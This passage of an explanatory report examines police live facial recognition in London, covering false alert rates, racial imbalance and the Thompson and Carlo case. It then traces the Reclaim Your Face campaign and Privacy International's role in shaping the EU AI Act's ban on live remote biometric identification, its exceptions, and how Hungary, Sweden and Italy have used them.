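| Correct alerts | 4 | 80 |
| False alerts | 17 | 17 |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 81% | 18% |
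| False alerts as a share of all faces | 0.017% | 0.017% |

A figure of 96% means 24 false alerts for every correct one. At one false alert per 6,000 faces, the police would get that result if they scanned 144,000 people and found a single wanted person. The 96% is a share of the alerts, not of everyone who walked past. Officers in those trials still had little reason to trust an alert, because nearly all of them flagged the wrong person.

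The 2025 results are much better on both measures. There were ten false alerts, or one for every 315,000 faces. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, false alerts made up at most about 1% of all alerts. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the police did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none.

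At the laboratory's rate, the same number of faces would have produced more than 500 false alerts. Part of the difference must come from the threshold, which the force raised to 0.64 in July 2024. The false alert rate does not measure how many people on the watchlist the system missed because of the higher threshold.

### Whether errors fall more often on black people

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, the source of the widely reported 80% figure. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

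Eight out of ten is a large imbalance, even in such a small sample. If a quarter of the people scanned were black and everyone had the same chance of causing a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black only about once in 2,400 times. On a standard test, the result is statistically significant unless black people made up more than about 44% of those scanned. They were 13.5% of Londoners in the 2021 census, but their share of the faces scanned was probably higher, since more than half of London's deployments took place in areas with an above-average proportion of black residents, according to research by Zoë Garbett in the London Assembly's *New report* (2026). Nobody knows the exact share, because the system does not record the ethnicity of passers-by.

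An imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at recognising black faces. If black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

Privacy International writes that the National Physical Laboratory confirmed the racial inaccuracies in 2024. That conflicts with the evidence in *Thompson and Carlo* about the laboratory's 2023 tests. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police, told the court that the tests showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race, and the claimants did not dispute this.

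The charity also cites a December 2025 newspaper report that police facial recognition was more likely to flag black and Asian people. That report was about software for retrospective searches. The Home Office says it has since tested a replacement and found it free of bias, and that forces can start using it in 2027.

The bias testing in the government's plan would address faults in the software, but not an imbalance caused by who was on the watchlist or where the police put the cameras.

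### *Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police*

A false alert led to the second major court case on live facial recognition. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black volunteer who works with young people, to his brother, whom the police wanted for breach of bail. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He proved his identity with a picture of his passport on his phone. Privacy International's submission dates the stop to May, the month he and Carlo began their claim.

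The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy that September and agreed in December to pay Thompson a settlement. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy. They argued that it gave officers so much discretion over where to use the cameras that the interference with people's rights was not in accordance with the law. A similar argument had succeeded in *Bridges*.

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be at a particular place. Holgate and Farbey found that these limits were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions when combined with the rules on watchlists, approval by senior officers and a compulsory proportionality assessment.

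Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, calculated for the claimants that the hotspot rule alone could allow cameras in 85% of the Metropolitan Police's area, or 62% on a later calculation. The judges refused to admit his reports because the size of the area did not show whether officers would choose places arbitrarily. They also rejected the Equality and Human Rights Commission's argument that the technology had become more intrusive since *Bridges*.

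The ruling weakens Privacy International's claim, made two months earlier, that the existing patchwork of law does not meet human rights requirements. But the ruling concerns only one police force's policy, and other forces may have looser ones.

The judgment does not decide whether live facial recognition is proportionate, which is the main point in the charity's case for a ban. The claimants accepted that the police could lawfully use the technology in some circumstances and did not argue proportionality. They brought no claim under the equality duty, and the judges called their submissions on discrimination "thin". *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) says the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judgment does not deal with permission to appeal and remains the law unless a higher court overturns it.

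## Reclaim Your Face and the EU AI Act

Britain does not yet have a law on facial recognition, so campaigners there have had to press for one. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, was already preparing rules on artificial intelligence in 2020 and had not ruled out a ban on biometric surveillance. Privacy International joined Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that set out to secure such a ban.

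### The coalition and Privacy International's part in it

Twelve human rights groups launched Reclaim Your Face on 12 November 2020, according to *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network of civil society organisations that coordinated the coalition. Seven of the groups made the announcement: EDRi, Access Now, and national organisations from Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, Czechia and Serbia. Privacy International was one of the other five members, so it belonged to the coalition from the start but did not lead the launch.

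Some of the national groups had already fought local cases. In Italy, Hermes Center helped journalists show that the city of Como had tested facial recognition for months without a clear legal framework, and the Italian data protection authority asked the city to turn it off. In Serbia, SHARE Foundation got Belgrade residents to photograph and map the cameras in their neighbourhoods.

Privacy International's documented contribution is smaller. In *Ban biometric mass surveillance*, it asked its followers to sign the coalition's petition, but only EU nationals could, which excluded most of its British supporters. It signed joint letters in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Its 2021 complaint about Clearview AI was one of several that campaign groups made together in five European countries. EDRi provided nearly all of the €46,786 that the petition's organisers declared, and Privacy International provided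 none.

### Why the coalition wanted a ban instead of safeguards

The coalition defines biometric mass surveillance as the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data in publicly accessible places. The definition covers shops and stadiums as well as streets, and it applies to software that recognises people by their walk or voice as well as by their face.

Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021) is a letter from 52 organisations, including Privacy International, to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. It argues that existing safeguards had failed. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data, with some exceptions, and operators of surveillance systems were using one of these by claiming that people had consented. A separate directive lets police process such data only where strictly necessary, but some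 national authorities had used facial recognition anyway. After campaigners stopped a system in Como, a similar one appeared in Turin. Individuals and charities had to discover and challenge each system separately, and the signatories wanted a law that would prevent such systems from being installed.

This is good evidence of weak enforcement, but better-funded regulators might also have solved that problem. The case for a ban without exceptions depends more on the signatories' second argument, that scanning crowds can never be proportionate. Privacy International makes the same argument in Britain.

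The definition left some doubt about how far the ban would go, because a court-approved search for one named suspect is not obviously indiscriminate or arbitrary, even though the cameras scan everybody. The coalition removed this doubt in 2022 by asking for a ban on all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. It described a system as remote if its cameras could scan several people from a distance, even if signs warned them.

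Governments' best argument for exceptions to a ban was that police might need facial recognition to find a missing person, stop a terrorist attack or locate someone suspected of a serious crime. In these cases police may know whom they are looking for and have very little time, and a complete ban would stop them using it even if a judge thought no other method would work. Sweden's government later made the same argument about gang violence, promising that police would use the technology only where absolutely necessary to find a particular person. The letter to Reynders rejects exceptions in general but does not discuss such emergencies.

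Some governments wanted much broader exemptions. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* quotes minutes of a November 2022 meeting at which France insisted on excluding security and defence from the law "at all costs". Eight other countries, including Italy, Hungary and Sweden, later supported the French position. The example of a missing child is a much weaker justification for a national security exemption, because such an exemption does not depend on any particular emergency.

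### The European Citizens' Initiative

The coalition's petition was a European Citizens' Initiative, which obliges the European Commission to respond if a million EU citizens sign, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. The Commission must explain its decision but does not have to propose a law. The Commission's *New initiative ban biometric mass surveillance practices registered* (2021) announced the registration on 7 January 2021.

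Signing opened on 17 February, and by the end of March more than 43,500 people had signed. The total then grew slowly, to 61,000 in October and 70,000 the following May. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* explains that the Commission extended the usual 12-month signing period to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. The final total was almost 80,000, or about 8% of the million needed. Almost 30,000 of the signatories were German.

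Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) attributes the low number of signatures partly to the organisers' refusal to buy targeted social media advertising, which all six successful initiatives up to then had used. That may explain some of the shortfall, but 84 of the 90 initiatives ever started had not reached a million signatures either. The article also quotes an unnamed insider at an EU advisory body who called the petition the "most politically powerful" of its kind. The petition did not oblige the Commission to act, so any influence it had came through the campaigners' lobbying.

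### From the Commission's proposal to the final law

The Commission published its proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. It included a ban on remote biometric identification, the Act's term for identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data with a database. Reclaim Your Face's *Our movement gathered in Brussels* lists three weaknesses in the ban:

- It covered only live use, so police could record a crowd and identify people hours later.
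- It covered only the police, so a council or supermarket could still scan people.
- It had wide exceptions, which the coalition feared would become a "blueprint" for mass surveillance.

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's two main data protection bodies, called for a broader ban. Their support was important because they were official regulators with no stake in the campaign. The Supervisor's office did not oppose all biometrics, but its representative Xabier Lareo argued in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* that mass surveillance in public was unnecessary and disproportionate, and could deter people from gathering or speaking freely.

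The European Parliament took a similar view that October in a non-binding resolution on police use of AI. On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations, including Privacy International, asked its members to put that position into the Act. In their letter, in Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), they demanded that the ban have no exceptions and cover private companies, all public bodies and retrospective identification.

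The coalition reported the next month that 177 members of the Parliament supported a stronger ban, although only 43 had individually proposed one. It counted 24 of the 43 as representing 158 members because some had proposed amendments on behalf of their whole political group. The figure of 177 is therefore a reasonable guide to the groups' positions but not a count of individual supporters. Of the 43, 18 wanted a complete ban on live use but would have left the rules on retrospective use unchanged.

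According to EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), national ministers, by contrast, agreed a position in December 2022 that would have weakened the Commission's ban, with Germany and reportedly Austria dissenting. The Parliament voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live use. That September, Privacy International and more than 100 other organisations wrote again. Biometric Update's *Civil society groups want broader restrictions on biometrics use in AI Act* reports that they also wanted the Act to classify handheld biometric scanners as high-risk.

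The two sides then had to agree on one text. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes a proposal for the Parliament to accept limited live use by police in return for concessions elsewhere in the Act. The two sides reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, after three days of talks, and the Parliament passed the law in March 2024. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* notes that the agreement departed from the full ban the Parliament had supported. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the Parliament, called the final text an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*.

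### What Article 5 forbids and permits

Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI, has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places since 2 February 2025. Places that are privately owned or require a ticket can count as publicly accessible. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay, because the Act treats near-instant identification as live. The ban does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

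The ban has three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of a listed crime for which the maximum sentence is at least four years

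The list's 16 entries include terrorism, murder, rape and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. The list does not include ordinary theft.

Each exception applies only in countries that pass a law adopting it, and a country may adopt fewer exceptions or set stricter conditions. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need advance permission from a court or an independent administrative authority, with limits on the place, the time and the people they may look for. If they cannot get permission in time, they can start at once but must request it within 24 hours. They must also report each use to the data protection authority and to the authority that enforces the AI Act.

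EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) objects that in some countries an administrative authority may be part of the police. It also criticises the ban for not covering borders and migration detention centres, and the Act for exempting national security. The national security exemption is potentially the widest gap, because a government that relies on it avoids the whole Act, not just the ban.

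Retrospective identification is legal under weaker rules. The Act classifies it as high-risk, so the systems need independent testing. The police may not use them for untargeted searches with no link to a crime. The police also need permission from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, but they can request it up to 48 hours after the search begins. They need no permission to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exemption covers one of the most common uses of the technology, searching a database for the person in a CCTV still.

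These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The rules on retrospective searches therefore start 16 months late, while the ban on live use is unaffected.

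EDRi argued in 2024 that police could not use retrospective identification until their countries updated their laws. This claim is doubtful, because the Act requires a new national law for live use but not for retrospective use. Until the postponed rules apply, existing national and data protection law governs retrospective use.

### A terrorism suspect in a railway station

Suppose police learn that a man they suspect of planning a bombing will pass through a city's main station this afternoon. They have his photograph and want to use the station's cameras to find him.

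The ban that the coalition demanded in 2022 would have prevented this, because the cameras would scan everyone in the station and the ban made no exception for terrorism. Officers could still carry his photograph and watch the CCTV screens themselves. If he got away, they could not use facial recognition on the day's recordings to trace him, because the ban would also cover retrospective use.

Under the final Act, the search is illegal unless national law permits it. Where it does, police could ask for permission to scan faces in that station for the afternoon, once they had assessed the effect on people's rights. If the man were due in twenty minutes, they could switch on the cameras and apply for permission afterwards. Two qualified people would generally have to confirm a match separately before officers acted on it.

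The police could not add several hundred suspected burglars to the watchlist, or leave the system running for the rest of the month in case another suspect came by. In London, by contrast, the Metropolitan Police search for thousands of people at once.

If a bomb exploded and the police had only a CCTV image of an unknown man, they could compare it with a database without asking a court. Once the postponed rules apply, they would normally need permission to search stored footage later to trace his movements.

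The Act therefore allows what governments wanted in their strongest example, but its conditions rule out routine scanning for long lists of people. The coalition's basic objection remains, since the software would still scan every traveller in the station.

### How countries have used the exceptions

Hungary changed its law in March 2025, about six weeks after the ban took effect. Police there could previously use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by detention. They can now use it for any infraction, including jaywalking and attending a banned Pride march, according to EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*.

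EDRi's *Legal analysis* concludes that the Hungarian law breaches Article 5. Attending a Pride march is not one of the listed serious crimes, so the exceptions could not justify live identification of the marchers. But Hungarian police work from video footage, and the ban does not apply if they search it well after the event. The argument depends on whether they can process the footage quickly enough for the Act to treat the search as live.

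Sweden's parliament used the exceptions in May 2026, when it voted to allow live facial recognition from 1 July, with every party except the Centre Party in favour. *Nu kopplas övervakningskamerorna till AI*, an article in the left-wing Swedish newspaper Flamman, says police can use thousands of existing public cameras to look for people they believe have committed, or will commit, serious crimes such as murder. A prosecutor or court must give permission except in urgent cases, and police must report each use to the data protection authority.

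Police in southern Sweden planned to start using real-time facial recognition in Malmö in autumn 2026. Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, reports that they hoped to catch more people who carry out contract killings. The Swedish Bar Association had opposed parts of the proposal, including the prosecutor's power to authorise its use and the absence of a public representative. The first objection is serious, because prosecutors also have an interest in catching the suspect, and the Act requires any authorising body other than a court to be independent.

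Sweden is also preparing national rules for retrospective identification by police and customs officers. Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* (2025) is the government's consultation on them.

Italy has also switched on live facial recognition, as McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. In 2021, the Italian data protection authority rejected a live system the police had bought, and the coalition presented Italy's moratorium on facial recognition in public places as an example to the rest of Europe.

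EDRi wrote in 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and warned that the Act might encourage governments to legalise it. Sweden's law fits that prediction, but the Act may not have caused it, since the earlier rules for police already let countries authorise biometric processing where strictly necessary. Without the Act, Sweden might have passed a similar law with fewer limits.

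### What the campaign can take credit for

The coalition calls the ban in the Commission's proposal a direct result of civil society's work. The timing makes some influence plausible. In early 2020 the Commission had planned only to classify remote biometric identification as high-risk, and in April 2021 it proposed a partial ban. But 116 members of the European Parliament had also written to the Commission, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had called for a halt to automated recognition in public. It is impossible to separate the coalition's effect from theirs.

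The evidence that it influenced the Parliament is better. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act, said in 2021 that a prohibition was not the right approach. In May 2022, after campaigners had met members working on the Act and sent their open letter, he announced that he would propose a wider ban on live use. He did not support extending the ban to retrospective use.

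The final Article 5 met none of the letter's three main demands. It does not cover private companies, it leaves retrospective identification legal, and it keeps exceptions for the police. The coalition did better on a related point, because the Act bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Dozens of members had proposed bans of this kind in 2022. This ban is closest to Privacy International's own work, because it targets the practice the charity had complained about in the Clearview case. That does not show that the complaints led to the ban.

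Privacy International now cites the Act to British ministers as an example, although the coalition had sought much stricter rules. The Act allows some live identification under three exceptions, but the charity's February 2026 submission applies those exceptions only to retrospective searches. That is stricter than EU law but would still allow some of the retrospective searches that the charity asked the European Parliament to prohibit in 2022.
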